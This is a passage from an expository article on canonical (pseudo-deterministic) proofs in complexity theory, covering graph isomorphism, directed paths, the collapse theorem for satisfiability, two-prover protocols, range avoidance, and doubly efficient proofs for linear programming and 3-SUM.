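There may be too many automorphisms to list, so V works with a small set of generators, whose combinations give all the others. It goes through the vertices in order. For each vertex, it computes one automorphism for every place the vertex can go while the earlier vertices stay fixed. It combines each of these with its current isomorphism and keeps the result that sends the vertex to the smallest number. For two graphs with 20 vertices and all possible edges, V compares 20 candidates for the first vertex, 19 for the second, and so on down to 2 for the nineteenth, for a total of 209 candidates instead of all 20! isomorphisms.

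A canonical isomorphism is a weaker requirement than a canonical labeling, which Babai and Eugene Luks studied in the early 1980s. A canonical labeling renumbers the vertices of each graph, without reference to any other graph, so that isomorphic graphs become identical. Anyone who can compute canonical labelings can decide isomorphism by comparing the results. Goldwasser and colleagues note that nobody knows whether being able to decide isomorphism is also enough to compute canonical labelings.

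### The first shortest path

In graph isomorphism, V needs coins and hidden choices to check that something does not exist. When V has very little memory, it can do this without either. NL is the class of questions that a machine with memory proportional to log n can answer by guessing. In a graph with a million vertices, a vertex number takes 20 bits, so such a machine can remember a few vertices but not a whole path. We can think of its guesses as a message from a prover that V reads once, from left to right, and cannot store.

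The standard search problem for this class is to find a path from a vertex s to a vertex t in a directed graph. If V guesses the path one step at a time, it may output any path from s to t. Goldwasser and colleagues choose the lexicographically first shortest path as the canonical one.

Suppose we want a path from 1 to 5 in a graph with edges from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, from 3 and 4 to 5, from 2 to 6, and from 6 to 5. V first establishes that the shortest path has two steps. It then checks the neighbors of 1 in order for one that is a single step from 5. It rejects 2, accepts 3, and outputs the path 1, 3, 5. V cannot go in circles because the remaining distance falls at every step. If V instead moved to the first neighbor from which 5 can be reached at all, and the graph also had an edge from 2 back to 1, V would move back and forth between 1 and 2 forever.

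To reject vertex 2, V needs proof that there is no path of the required length. Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently showed in the late 1980s that such proofs exist, a result written as NL = coNL. Their method relies on counting. Suppose V has established that exactly 40 vertices lie within three steps of s. To prove that t is not one of them, V goes through all the vertices in order and, for each one, either guesses a path of at most three steps from s or moves on. If it finds 40 vertices and none of them is t, then t is more than three steps away. If it guesses badly and finds fewer than 40, it outputs ⊥. V needs to store only the count and its current position.

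V gets the number 40 from the count for two steps. A vertex lies within three steps of s if it lies within two steps or has an incoming edge from a vertex that does. Once V knows how many vertices lie within two steps, it can prove either answer for every vertex, so it can count those within three steps.

The result covers every search problem in NL, because a machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many states, and a successful run is a path from its starting state to a final one. The result depends on no unproved assumption, and V never outputs a noncanonical answer. The same argument would work for NP if NP equaled coNP, but most theorists believe they differ, and satisfiability probably has no constant-round canonical proof.

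### Questions that a prover can settle either way

For both graphs and paths, the canonical answer comes from a series of yes-or-no questions, and the prover can prove whichever answer is true. AM ∩ coAM is the class of questions for which a prover can do this with a constant number of messages. One such question is whether an isomorphism exists that agrees with certain choices and maps the next vertex to vertex r. If one exists, the prover sends it. If not, the prover takes the hidden-choice test.

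Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a search problem has a constant-round canonical proof if and only if a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can solve it with an oracle for problems in AM ∩ coAM. These may be promise problems, but the algorithm must never query the oracle on an input outside the promise.

Given a canonical proof, an algorithm can find s(x) by asking for one bit at a time, as in the theorem about BPP. The prover can prove the value of each bit, whether 1 or 0, by running the canonical proof, so these questions are in AM ∩ coAM.

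In the other direction, suppose that an algorithm A solves the problem by asking such questions. Each question may depend on earlier answers, and settling them one at a time would increase the number of messages. Instead, the prover runs A by itself, sends V the complete list of questions and answers, and proves all the answers at the same time. V then runs A with these answers and checks that it asks the listed questions. If the prover has lied, all the answers before its first false one are true, so A really does ask that question. The prover then has to prove a false claim about it, and V will almost certainly detect this.

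This is also why A must not ask questions outside the promise. The prover might have convincing proofs of both answers to such a question, and its choice between them might change A's later questions and its output.

The theorem has versions for one-message proofs, with MA ∩ coMA in place of AM ∩ coAM if V tosses coins and NP ∩ coNP if it does not. It also implies that V gains nothing by hiding its coin tosses if the prover is powerful enough. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed this for yes-or-no questions in 1986, and the theorem extends their result to canonical answers.

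A prover can help V find a canonical generator modulo a prime p, a problem that matters for public cryptographic parameters. The prover could send the prime factors of p − 1, which let V quickly test whether a given number is a generator. V could then try 2, 3, 4 and so on until it found one. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, the smallest generator is at most a fixed power of log p, so the search would be short. V would rule out the smaller numbers itself, so this would be a canonical proof in a single message. Goldwasser and colleagues list the problem as open when the hypothesis is not assumed, along with finding large primes.

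Nobody knows whether canonical proofs exist for every problem that always has an easy-to-check answer. One such problem is finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which is a choice of strategies where no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

### A prover that supplies the randomness

Randomized algorithms can both find and check answers in polynomial time for another large class of problems, called search-BPP. For these problems, the prover can give V a fixed substitute for coin tosses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that all problems in the class have one-message canonical proofs, but V needs subexponential time and the guarantee holds only for infinitely many input lengths.

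The proof starts from a function that Miltersen, Vinodchandran and Watanabe found in 1999. For infinitely many input lengths, no polynomial-size circuit can compute it. But a prover can prove each of its values, 0 or 1, in a single message to a verifier that runs in half-exponential time. A running time f(n) is half-exponential if f(f(n)) is about 2^n. Such a running time eventually exceeds every polynomial but stays below 2^(n^ε) for every ε > 0.

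1. The prover sends a table of the function's values and proves that it is correct.
2. V uses a construction by Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson to turn the table into a list of strings that look random to any polynomial-size circuit.
3. V runs the ordinary search algorithm with each string in turn as its coin tosses, and tests every result.
4. V outputs the first result that passes.

The table has only one correct version, so the list is always the same, and so is the first result that passes, unless a test goes wrong, which is rare. At lengths where the function is easy for small circuits, the strings may not look random, so they may all fail even though truly random strings would usually work.

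Oliveira and Santhanam's earlier method takes a similar amount of time without a prover, but it applies only to dense sets of strings such as the primes. With a prover, the set need not be dense, and the input can be any string instead of just a length. Holden (2017), in *A Note on Unconditional Subexponential-Time Pseudo-deterministic Algorithms for BPP Search Problems*, then gave algorithms that need no prover. They cover all of search-BPP in subexponential time, again for infinitely many input lengths, but they are reliable only for inputs drawn from a distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample. On particular inputs, they may not consistently return one answer. Whether every search-BPP problem has a constant-round canonical proof with a polynomial-time verifier remained open.

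### Canonical strings that V cannot check

*Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential-time Arthur Merlin* (Chen, Li and Liang, 2024) extends the method behind the 2023 prime algorithm to proofs. The task is to find n-bit strings with a property that at least half of all n-bit strings have. V may be unable to check the property, as long as a prover can convince V when a string lacks it. This covers Tell's example of a string that lists all the values of a function that only large circuits can compute. If a small circuit does compute the function, the prover can show V that circuit.

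In their protocol, an honest prover always leads V to the same n-bit string, and a dishonest prover can make V output something other than that string or ⊥ with probability at most 1/3. V runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning 2^((log n)^c) for some constant c. The canonical string has the desired property for infinitely many n. At other lengths, V may output a string that lacks the property, with no indication that it does. The protocol therefore guarantees a unique answer at every length but a correct one only at infinitely many lengths, whereas the definition by Goldwasser and colleagues requires both at every length.

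V also needs advice, a short string that depends only on n and that the protocol does not compute. With the wrong advice, there is still at most one string that the prover can get V to output, but it may differ from the one V would output with the correct advice. This protects V from the prover, but whoever supplies the advice may be able to influence which string is canonical. Chen, Li and Liang corrected errors in several sections of their paper in September 2025, and in June 2026 they removed a flawed claim that their proofs had not used.

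The result probably does not extend to problems whose input is more than a length. In range avoidance, the input is a circuit that turns n bits into a longer string, and the task is to find a string that the circuit never outputs. Chen, Li and Liang consider it unlikely that this problem has a constant-round canonical proof, even with advice. Building on work by Chen, Hirahara and Ren, Li (2023) solved it in a model with two rival provers in *Symmetric Exponential Time Requires Near-Maximum Circuit Size*. Each prover sends one message to V, which is deterministic and finds the canonical answer as long as one prover is honest.

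Programs that output one fixed string or ⊥ can also be used to measure how much information a string contains. In *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider programs that output a string x for at least one sequence of guesses and never output anything but x or ⊥. They define the complexity of x as the smallest sum of such a program's length and the logarithm of its running time. They show that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, describing some pairs of strings together has much lower complexity than describing one string and then using it to describe the other. Proving this without that assumption would require better methods for constructing canonical strings.

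### How powerful must the prover be?

The definition allows the prover unlimited computing power, but some of the protocols need much less:

| Search problem | Messages | What the prover must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Any NP search problem | grows with the input | solve problems that need polynomial memory |
| Graph isomorphism, hidden coins | constant | decide whether graphs are isomorphic |
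| Graph isomorphism, public coins | constant | much more, in the only known protocol |
| Paths in directed graphs | one | compute in polynomial time |
| Search-BPP, subexponential verifier | one | compute a table of a very hard function (the theorem assumes unlimited power) |

Public coins matter for graph isomorphism because V can no longer hide its choice. Goldwasser and Sipser's general method for replacing hidden coins turns the question into one about the size of a set. For every graph with n vertices, the number of differently numbered copies multiplied by the number of automorphisms is n!. The path 1–2–3 has three copies and two automorphisms, and a triangle has one copy and six automorphisms, so the product is 6 for both. Together, the path and the triangle give 12 pairs, each consisting of a copy of either graph and one of that copy's automorphisms. The path and the three-vertex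 star have the same copies, so they give only 6 pairs.

To show that two graphs are not isomorphic, the prover therefore has to show that there are 2 · n! pairs rather than n!. V publishes a random rule that assigns a short code to every pair, and picks a random code. The prover must present a pair with that code. Such a pair is up to twice as likely to exist when there are 2 · n! pairs, so V can tell the two cases apart after enough repetitions. But the prover has to search an enormous set for a pair with the right code, and the ability to decide isomorphism does not obviously help with that. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether graph isomorphism has a canonical proof with public coins and a prover no more powerful than a polynomial-time machine with an oracle for graph isomorphism.

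They also ask whether, if a limited prover can convince V of some correct answer, a prover with the same limits can convince it of the canonical one. It can for graph isomorphism, if V's coins are hidden. A prover that can decide isomorphism can find the first isomorphism one vertex at a time and pass all the tests. A prover that can decide satisfiability can find a formula's first satisfying assignment one variable at a time. But to prove with the sum-check protocol that this assignment is the first, the prover has to add up values over exponentially many assignments, which appears to be much harder. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2019) limits the prover further, to polynomial time, for problems solvable in polynomial time.

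## Why do satisfiability and similar problems probably lack short proofs of a canonical answer?

A prover can show that a formula is satisfiable by sending one satisfying assignment. The prover probably needs either a long exchange with the verifier or a competing prover to show that this assignment is the canonical one. Short proofs of a canonical assignment would also give short proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable, and most theorists believe that such proofs do not exist in general.

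### The collapse theorem

Satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient translation turns any NP question into one about whether some formula is satisfiable. Many other problems, such as finding a clique of a given size, are also NP-complete. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if even one NP-complete problem has a constant-round canonical proof, then NP ⊆ coNP/poly and the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level.

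The suffix "/poly" means that the verifier V also gets a trusted advice string of polynomial length that depends only on the input's length. NP ⊆ coNP/poly therefore means that, for each length n, every unsatisfiable n-bit formula has a short proof of unsatisfiability that V can check using the same advice string.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved the one-message case for a deterministic V in 1996. Goldwasser and colleagues extended the result to a randomized V and any constant number of messages.

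The theorem covers every rule for choosing the canonical assignment, not only "lexicographically first". Its proof shows that a canonical choice made by any rule can be used to prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment. A cleverer rule therefore cannot avoid the need to prove that certain assignments do not exist.

### Fixing the coins

The first step removes V's coin tosses. We use the two-message form of the proof, in which V sends its coins and the prover replies. A sequence of coins is good for a formula x if some reply makes V output the canonical answer s(x) and every other reply makes it output either s(x) or ⊥.

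For any given 2,000-bit formula, 25,000 repetitions bring the chance that a random sequence is bad below 2^(−2002). There are at most 2^2000 such formulas, so the chance that a random sequence is bad for at least one of them is less than one in four. At least three quarters of all sequences are therefore good for every 2,000-bit formula.

One good coin sequence for each input length can serve as advice. With its coins fixed, V is deterministic and the prover sends a single message, so the rest of the argument can follow the 1996 proof. Leonard Adleman used a similar argument to show that fixed advice can replace the coins of any BPP algorithm.

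### A winner for every pair

We can combine two formulas x and y of the same length into one formula, "x or y", after renaming their variables so that they share none. An assignment satisfies the combined formula if it satisfies x, y or both.

If at least one of the two formulas is satisfiable, the combined formula has a canonical satisfying assignment. We call x the winner if this assignment satisfies x but not y, and y the winner if it satisfies y but not x. If it satisfies both, the winner is whichever formula comes first in dictionary order. We always write the earlier formula first so that "x or y" and "y or x" have the same winner.

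The winner is always satisfiable. If only one of the formulas is satisfiable, it wins. If both are, the rule behind s determines the winner, and canonical soundness prevents the prover from changing it. With an ordinary proof, the prover could make either formula win by sending an assignment that satisfies it.

For other NP-complete problems, the argument has to translate the question about the pair into a single instance of the problem, and then turn the solution back into a solution for x or y. The standard translations between NP-complete problems allow this, but the argument would not work for every conceivable kind of proof. *Does NP=UP?* (2003), a post on the blog *Computational Complexity*, lists a related open problem, which is whether the hierarchy would collapse if every NP question had a proof system in which each true claim has exactly one proof. That one proof would automatically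 be canonical, so a collapse theorem covering all kinds of proof would settle the problem. But the argument needs a satisfying assignment, and the unique proof that a formula is satisfiable need not reveal one.

### A short list of losers

The satisfiable formulas of length n now form a tournament in which each pair has one winner. With m formulas there are m(m − 1)/2 matches, so a formula loses (m − 1)/2 of them on average. At least one formula therefore loses to at least half of the others.

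We add that formula to a list S, then remove it and all the formulas that beat it from consideration. At most (m − 1)/2 formulas remain. We repeat this with the remaining formulas until none are left. *The Consequences of Eliminating NP Solutions* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2006) explains that S ends up with at most log₂(m + 1) formulas. For formulas of 1,000 bits, S has at most 1,000 members and takes up at most a million bits. Every satisfiable formula of that length is either on the list or beats some formula on it.

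Suppose that there are just four satisfiable formulas, A, B, C and D, and that the canonical assignments give these results:

| Match | Winner |
|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| A and C | C |
| A and D | A |
| B and C | B |
| B and D | D |
| C and D | D |

B loses more than half of its matches, to A and D. We put B on the list and remove A, B and D. Only C is left, so S consists of B and C. The results need not follow any ranking, since here A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

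Now take an unsatisfiable formula U, such as "a and not a". U loses to both B and C, because no assignment satisfies it. The prover can prove these two results by giving the canonical assignments for "U or B" and "U or C". It cannot prove the same about a satisfiable formula:

- A loses to C but beats B, so the prover cannot show that B wins.
- D beats both B and C.
- B and C are on the list, so V rejects any claim that they are unsatisfiable.

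In general, V's advice consists of the good coins and the list S. To prove that x is unsatisfiable, the prover sends, for each formula on S, the message that leads V to the canonical assignment for the pair of x and that formula. V accepts if x is not on the list and loses every match. A formula has a proof that V accepts exactly when it is unsatisfiable.

### Why the hierarchy collapses

A question at the fourth level of the hierarchy has the form "is there a w such that for every x there is a y such that for every z some easily checked condition holds?" The last part, "for every z the condition holds", is true exactly when the formula describing a z that violates the condition is unsatisfiable. With the right advice, we can replace this part with "there is a proof of unsatisfiability", which merges with "there is a y" and leaves only three levels.

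We can ask for the advice at the start, together with w, instead of being given it, and require that it work. It works if every formula of the relevant length has either a satisfying assignment or a proof of unsatisfiability, but not both. This condition has the form "for every ... there is ...", so the whole question still fits in the third level. The same step brings every higher level down to the third.

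For one-message proofs without coins, Hemaspaandra and colleagues obtained a deeper collapse, to the second level. The only advice in that case is the list S. As Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra explain, each formula on the list can come with a satisfying assignment, which V checks. Every match then has exactly one winner, so V always reaches a definite verdict, though the verdict may be false if the list is wrong. The deeper collapse follows from this property by known theorems. The same precaution does not work for coins, because a match may have two possible winners under a bad coin sequence, and nothing attached to the sequence shows that it is good.

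### Would it help to know how many answers there are?

If a formula is known to have exactly ten satisfying assignments, the prover can give a canonical proof by sending all ten, and V outputs the first. But if it is known only to have one or two, a prover can send one and leave out the other without V detecting it. The argument needs only this second kind of case, because each match in the tournament has one or two satisfiable formulas. Even a general one-message method for reducing "one or two answers" to one would therefore collapse the hierarchy.

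Eliminating answers is easy if we don't mind sometimes eliminating all of them. If the prover sends two satisfying assignments and V outputs the later one, V never outputs the formula's first satisfying assignment. But if the formula has only one satisfying assignment, V has nothing to output.

Permitting a few answers instead of one does not avoid the problem either. *Open Questions in the Theory of Semifeasible Computation* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2005) surveys the results for one-message proofs without coins. For every constant k, a general method for reducing k + 1 possible answers to k would collapse the hierarchy to its second level. A method that always leaves at most n^α answers for inputs of length n, for any fixed α below 1, would do the same. With α = 1/2, this allows up to 1,000 answers for an input of a million bits. The known technique seems to stop working when the number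 of permitted answers reaches about n.

Valiant and Vazirani's method adds random constraints to a formula until, with reasonable probability, exactly one satisfying assignment is left. Different coin tosses can leave different assignments, so the remaining assignment is not canonical.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is conditional, and an unconditional version would be at least as hard to prove as P ≠ NP. If P equaled NP, V could find the first satisfying assignment without a prover, one variable at a time.

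The theorem also applies only to proofs that work for every satisfiable formula. If the canonical proof failed on a few formulas, one of them might lose to every member of S despite being satisfiable, and V would wrongly accept a proof that it is unsatisfiable. The theorem therefore does not rule out canonical proofs for most formulas, or for special families. It also does not conflict with the constant-round canonical proof for graph isomorphism, which is not known to be NP-complete. Together, the theorem and that proof suggest that finding isomorphisms is not NP-complete, since otherwise the hierarchy would collapse.

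The theorem still applies if V is given trusted advice. Its proof already uses advice, so the hierarchy would still collapse if satisfiability had canonical proofs that V could check only with one trusted string for each input length.

### Why a long conversation escapes

The theorem's third limitation is that it restricts the number of messages. The sum-check protocol can prove that a satisfying assignment is lexicographically first, but it needs about one round for each variable. The collapse argument fails at its first step for this protocol, because the prover must commit itself before it learns V's coins.

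Suppose a dishonest prover claims that (1, 0) is the first satisfying assignment of the formula "a or b", although the first is (0, 1). V works with the polynomial (1 − a)(a + b − ab). When a and b are each 0 or 1, the first factor is 1 if the assignment comes before (1, 0) and 0 otherwise, and the second factor is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. The prover has to claim that the polynomial's values at the four assignments add up to 0, but they add up to 1.

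In the first round, the prover should send the sum over b = 0 and b = 1, which is 1 − a². But its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, so V would reject the claim immediately. The prover can instead send 1 − 2a, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and −1, which add up to 0. V then replaces a with a random number. The two polynomials agree only at a = 0 and a = 2, so if V picks from about a billion numbers, it misses the false claim with probability about two in a billion.

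If the prover knew in advance that V would pick 2, the lie would always work. Both polynomials equal −3 at that point, so the new claim would be true, and the prover could answer honestly from then on. Publishing a fixed sequence of coins as advice would give the prover this knowledge.

In the two-message form of a constant-round proof, the prover sees all the coins before it replies anyway, so fixing them does no harm. Converting a proof to this form lengthens the messages each time a round is removed. The messages stay polynomial in length if the number of rounds is constant, but not in general if that number grows with the input.

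The long conversation also requires a very powerful prover. For a formula with 100 variables, the first message is a sum over the 2^99 settings of the other variables. A computer that added a billion billion values per second would need about 20,000 years, unless someone found a shortcut for that formula.

### Two opposed provers

With two provers, V can find the lexicographically first satisfying assignment using one message from each and no coin tosses. Each prover sends an assignment. V discards any that do not satisfy the formula and outputs the lexicographically first of those that remain, or ⊥ if none do.

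Suppose that one prover is honest and able to find the first satisfying assignment, though V does not know which prover this is. The other can send an invalid assignment, a later one or the same one, but it cannot send a valid earlier one because none exists. For the formula "a or b", V's output depends on the two messages as follows:

| First prover sends | Second sends 00 | Second sends 01 | Second sends 10 | Second sends 11 |
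|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | ⊥ | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| **01** | **01** | **01** | **01** | **01** |
| 10 | 10 | 01 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 01 | 10 | 11 |

If either prover sends 01, V outputs 01 whatever the other does. Neither prover has to prove that earlier assignments are invalid. V relies on the honest prover to find the first satisfying assignment, which requires only the ability to decide satisfiability. The sum-check protocol seems to need a far more powerful prover.

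The guarantee depends on the honest prover's ability to find the first satisfying assignment, as well as on its honesty. Suppose it overlooks the first four satisfying assignments and sends the fifth. A rival that knows all five can make V output any of the first four by sending that one, or the fifth by sending something later. If neither prover is honest, they can make V output any satisfying assignment.

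This protocol is an example of single-valued symmetric computation. Li defines it by two conditions on a deterministic polynomial-time V and an answer y:

- The first prover has a message that makes V output y, whatever the second prover sends.
- The second prover has a message that makes V output y, whatever the first prover sends.

Tell notes that in a table like the one above, some row and some column contain only y. Every row crosses every column in one cell, so only one answer can fill both a row and a column. The two provers send their messages in parallel, so neither can adapt its message to the other's.

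Canetti and, independently, Russell and Sundaram introduced symmetric computation in the 1990s, in different but equivalent forms, according to *Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time* (2026). The strongest known version of the 1996 theorem, which Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra attribute to later work by Cai and colleagues, also uses this model. In that version, if a single prover could always prove a canonical satisfying assignment in one message, then two opposed provers could settle every question in the polynomial hierarchy, provided that V could also get answers to questions in NP ∩ coNP.

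### When V cannot check an answer alone

The satisfiability protocol works because V can check each assignment by itself. In range avoidance, where the task is to find a string that a given circuit C never outputs, V cannot do this. If the honest prover sends the first such string and the rival sends an earlier string that C does output, V needs an input on which C outputs the rival's string to show that the rival is wrong. But the honest prover sends its message without seeing the rival's, so it would have to include an input for every earlier string, and there may be exponentially many.

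Chen, Hirahara and Ren solved this problem for infinitely many input sizes, and Li for all of them, by choosing a different canonical answer. Suppose that C turns n bits into 2n bits. The answer comes from a binary tree:

1. List all strings of 2n bits in order, cut each into two halves, and use the halves as the labels of the leaves.
2. Go through the tree in a fixed order, finishing the left branch below each vertex, then the right branch, then the vertex itself.
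3. Label each vertex with the first n-bit string that C turns into the labels of its two children, joined together.
4. Stop at the first vertex for which no such string exists. The joined labels of its children are a string that C never outputs, and this is the canonical answer.

The process must stop somewhere, because the pairs of leaves include every 2n-bit string and C can output at most 2^n of them.

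The complete tree is far too large to send, with about two million leaves even for n = 10. But applying C repeatedly to the top label of a finished branch recovers all the labels below it. When the process stops, the finished part of the tree consists of at most 2n + 2 such branches. So for n = 10, a prover needs to send only the stopping point and at most 22 labels of 10 bits each.

If the two provers describe different trees, V finds a vertex they label differently and applies C to both labels. If the results are the same, the lexicographically later label is wrong, because the rule requires the first one. If the results differ, the provers also disagree about one of the vertex's children, and V moves to that child. After at most 2n + 1 steps, V reaches a leaf, where it knows the correct label. A similar check works if one prover claims that a vertex has no label and the other supplies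 one. V therefore needs only the two original messages to identify a false description.

Jin-Yi Cai proved that a randomized algorithm with an oracle for satisfiability can replace the two provers. With the oracle alone, it is easy to find some answer to range avoidance by guessing a random string and asking whether C ever outputs it, but almost every run returns a different string. Li's method uses the same oracle and gives a pseudodeterministic algorithm that works for every circuit.

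## Can the canonical answer be checked faster than any answer can be found?

For several well-studied problems, the canonical answer can be checked faster than the best known algorithms can find any answer. These problems are all in P, so the collapse theorem for satisfiability does not apply to them. A client could solve them alone and uses a prover only to save time.

Goemans and colleagues call a canonical proof doubly efficient if it limits the running time of both the prover and the verifier. Let T(n) be the time it takes to find any correct answer for an input of size n. The prover must run in time polynomial in T(n). The verifier must be faster than T(n) by a factor that grows without limit as n grows, and the two may exchange only a constant number of messages. Ideally, the prover also does little more work than an ordinary solver. Nobody has proved what T(n) is for these problems,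 so in practice T(n) means the best known running time, and a faster algorithm for finding answers can shrink or remove the verifier's advantage.

Most of their proofs work the same way. Suppose an answer has k parts, such as the three numbers in the 3-SUM problem below. The prover sends the lexicographically first answer, and V checks that it is correct. For each part, the prover then shows that no correct answer has the same earlier parts and a smaller value for that part. V therefore checks one answer and k proofs of nonexistence. One of the protocols for graph isomorphism has the same structure, but its prover has to decide isomorphism, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

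### Linear programming

In a linear program, we maximize a weighted sum c·x subject to the linear constraints Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where x is the vector of variables, A is a given matrix, and b and c are given vectors. There can be infinitely many optimal solutions. For example, if we maximize x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0, every point on the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has the optimal value 1. Goemans and colleagues choose the lexicographically greatest optimal solution, which has the largest possible x₁, then the largest possible x₂ given that x₁, and so on. In this example, it is (1, 0).

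V can check that a solution is optimal using the dual program, which minimizes b·y subject to Aᵀy ≥ c and y ≥ 0. For any y that meets these constraints, b·y is an upper bound on the original program's value, because c·x ≤ (Aᵀy)·x = y·(Ax) ≤ y·b. By the strong duality theorem, the smallest such bound equals the optimal value. The prover can therefore send x and y, and V checks that both satisfy their constraints and that c·x = b·y. In the example, the dual has one variable, which must be at least 1. Setting y = 1 proves that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both optimal, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

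To single out one solution, Goemans and colleagues add εx₁ + ε²x₂ + ... to the objective, for a tiny positive ε. The example's objective becomes (1 + ε)x₁ + (1 + ε²)x₂. With ε = 0.01, its value is 1.01 at (1, 0), 1.00505 in the middle of the edge and 1.0001 at (0, 1), so (1, 0) is the only optimum. The dual variable y must now be at least 1 + ε and at least 1 + ε². Its smallest possible value is therefore 1 + ε, which equals the objective value at (1, 0) and certifies that this solution is optimal. A prover that sent (0, 1) would need y = 1 + ε², which violates the first condition, so V would output ⊥. The proof is a single message, and V tosses no coins and never errs.

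If ε is too large, it can change which solutions are best. For example, when maximizing x₁ + x₂ subject to 10x₁ + 9x₂ ≤ 90, the optimum is (0, 10), with value 10, while (9, 0) has value 9. With ε = 0.5 these values become 12.5 and 13.5, so the wrong solution has the higher value. With ε = 0.1 they become 10.1 and 9.9. Goemans and colleagues set ε = 2^(−3L−2), where L measures the size of the program and its numbers. Two corners of the feasible region with different original values then differ by more than 2^(−2L), and the added terms change this difference by less than half of 2^(−2L). If two corners are tied, the first coordinate where they differ determines which has the higher value, because each later coordinate is multiplied by a further factor of ε.

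For a program with d variables and d constraints, V needs about d² arithmetic operations, mainly to multiply the matrix by two vectors. The best solver that Goemans and colleagues cite, from 2018, needs about d^2.37. For d = 10,000, V needs about 100 million operations and the solver needs about 3 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. No solver can be much faster than V, because reading a full matrix takes d² steps.

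However, this count ignores the length of the numbers. L is at least the number of variables plus the number of constraints. With 1,000 of each, the last added term, ε^1000, begins with about six million zeros in binary. Goemans and colleagues state that a precision of 2^(−O(L)) is still enough. But if the last variable does not appear in the original objective, two optimal solutions may differ only in that variable, and their new values then differ by about ε^1000. For such programs, V seems to need numbers about d times as long, which could cancel the saving.

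Another way to keep the numbers short is to certify the optimal value, then the largest x₁ among the optimal solutions, then the largest x₂, and so on. This takes d + 1 dual solutions. V needs about d³ operations to check them all, which is more than it would need to solve the program.

### Three numbers that add up to zero

In the 3-SUM problem, the input is three lists of n whole numbers, and the task is to pick one number from each so that they add up to 0. A simple algorithm sorts the lists and takes about n² steps. The canonical answer uses the earliest possible number from the first list, then from the second, then from the third. Take these lists:

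- A: 1, 6, 8
- B: 2, 7, 3
- C: −5, −9, −10

The two correct answers are (6, 3, −9) and (8, 2, −10). The first is canonical because 6 comes before 8. The prover must show that no correct answer starts with 1.

It does this by choosing a prime p and working with remainders modulo p, a method from a 2016 paper by Carmosino and colleagues. If three numbers add up to 0, their sum is also 0 modulo p. The reverse fails for some triples, which we can call false alarms. With p = 5, the only false alarm that starts with 1 is (1, 3, −9), whose sum is −5. The prover sends a list of all the false alarms, and V checks two things:

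1. Every triple on the list has a sum that is a multiple of p but is not 0.
2. The length of the list equals the total number of triples whose sum is 0 modulo p.

V can count these triples without going through them one by one. It writes each list as a polynomial whose exponents are the remainders modulo 5. The number 1 becomes x, list B becomes 2x² + x³ (since 2 and 7 both leave remainder 2), and list C becomes 2 + x. Their product is 4x³ + 4x⁴ + x⁵, where the coefficient of each power is the number of triples whose remainders add up to that exponent. Only x⁵ has an exponent divisible by 5, and its coefficient is 1, so the prover has to account for only one triple, which it has listed.

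Now suppose the prover tries to make V output (8, 2, −10). It must show that no correct answer starts with 1 or 6. Since 1 and 6 have the same remainder, all the coefficients double, and the prover must list two triples. The second is (6, 3, −9), but its sum is 0, so the prover cannot list it as a false alarm. A different prime would not help, because the count always includes true answers.

The second and third parts of the answer each still need a proof. The prover can give these proofs in the same way, though V could also check these cases itself in about n steps.

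The proof is short only if there are few false alarms. Goemans and colleagues show that a prover can find a suitable prime quickly. There are n³ triples, and each nonzero sum has at most about log n prime factors, so the first n^1.5 primes have an average of at most about n^1.5 · log n false alarms each. At most half of these primes can have more than twice the average, so the prover tries random primes until it finds one that doesn't. Producing the whole proof takes about n² steps, roughly as many as the simple solver takes. V takes about n^1.5 steps. According to the note *verifying co3SUM*, multiplying the polynomials and checking the listed triples take about n^1.5 steps each, while testing by trial division that p is prime takes only about n^0.75.

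For lists of a million numbers, n² is a trillion and n^1.5 is a billion. At a billion steps per second, the simple solver would take about 17 minutes and V would take one second.

But these figures leave out logarithmic factors, which matter at this size. With a prime p near one billion, we expect about a billion false alarms, because about one triple in p has a sum divisible by p. The list would take about 7.5 gigabytes. To multiply the polynomials, V would need about four fast Fourier transforms of length one billion, each taking around 30 billion steps. By this rough count, V is about eight times faster than the solver, not a thousand.

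Randomness allows a much faster check. *Improved Space Bounds for Subset Sum* (2024) describes a one-message proof by Akmal and colleagues that a 3-SUM instance has no solution. The proof's length and the running time of its randomized verifier are both close to n. Using such a proof for each of the three parts would give a canonical proof whose verifier V runs in nearly linear time. However, the definition of canonical proofs does not limit the prover's time.

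Without coins, a running time of n^1.5 may not be the best possible either. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (2018) finds little reason to think that it is. The paper also shows that a nearly linear V for 3-SUM would lead to a V that checks products of n × n Boolean matrices in close to n² steps without coins. Whether such a V exists is an open problem.

### Other problems

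Goemans and colleagues apply the scheme to several other problems. The table leaves out logarithmic factors, and ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which is below 2.372.

| Problem | Prover time | Verifier time | Type of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting set, total size m | m² | m | one message, no coins |
| Zero-weight triangle, n vertices | n³ | n^(2+ω/3), about n^2.79 | one message, no coins |
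| Orthogonal vectors, n vectors of length d | n²d² | nd | one message, coins |
| k-clique, n vertices | n^k | n^(⌊k/2⌋+2) | one message, coins |

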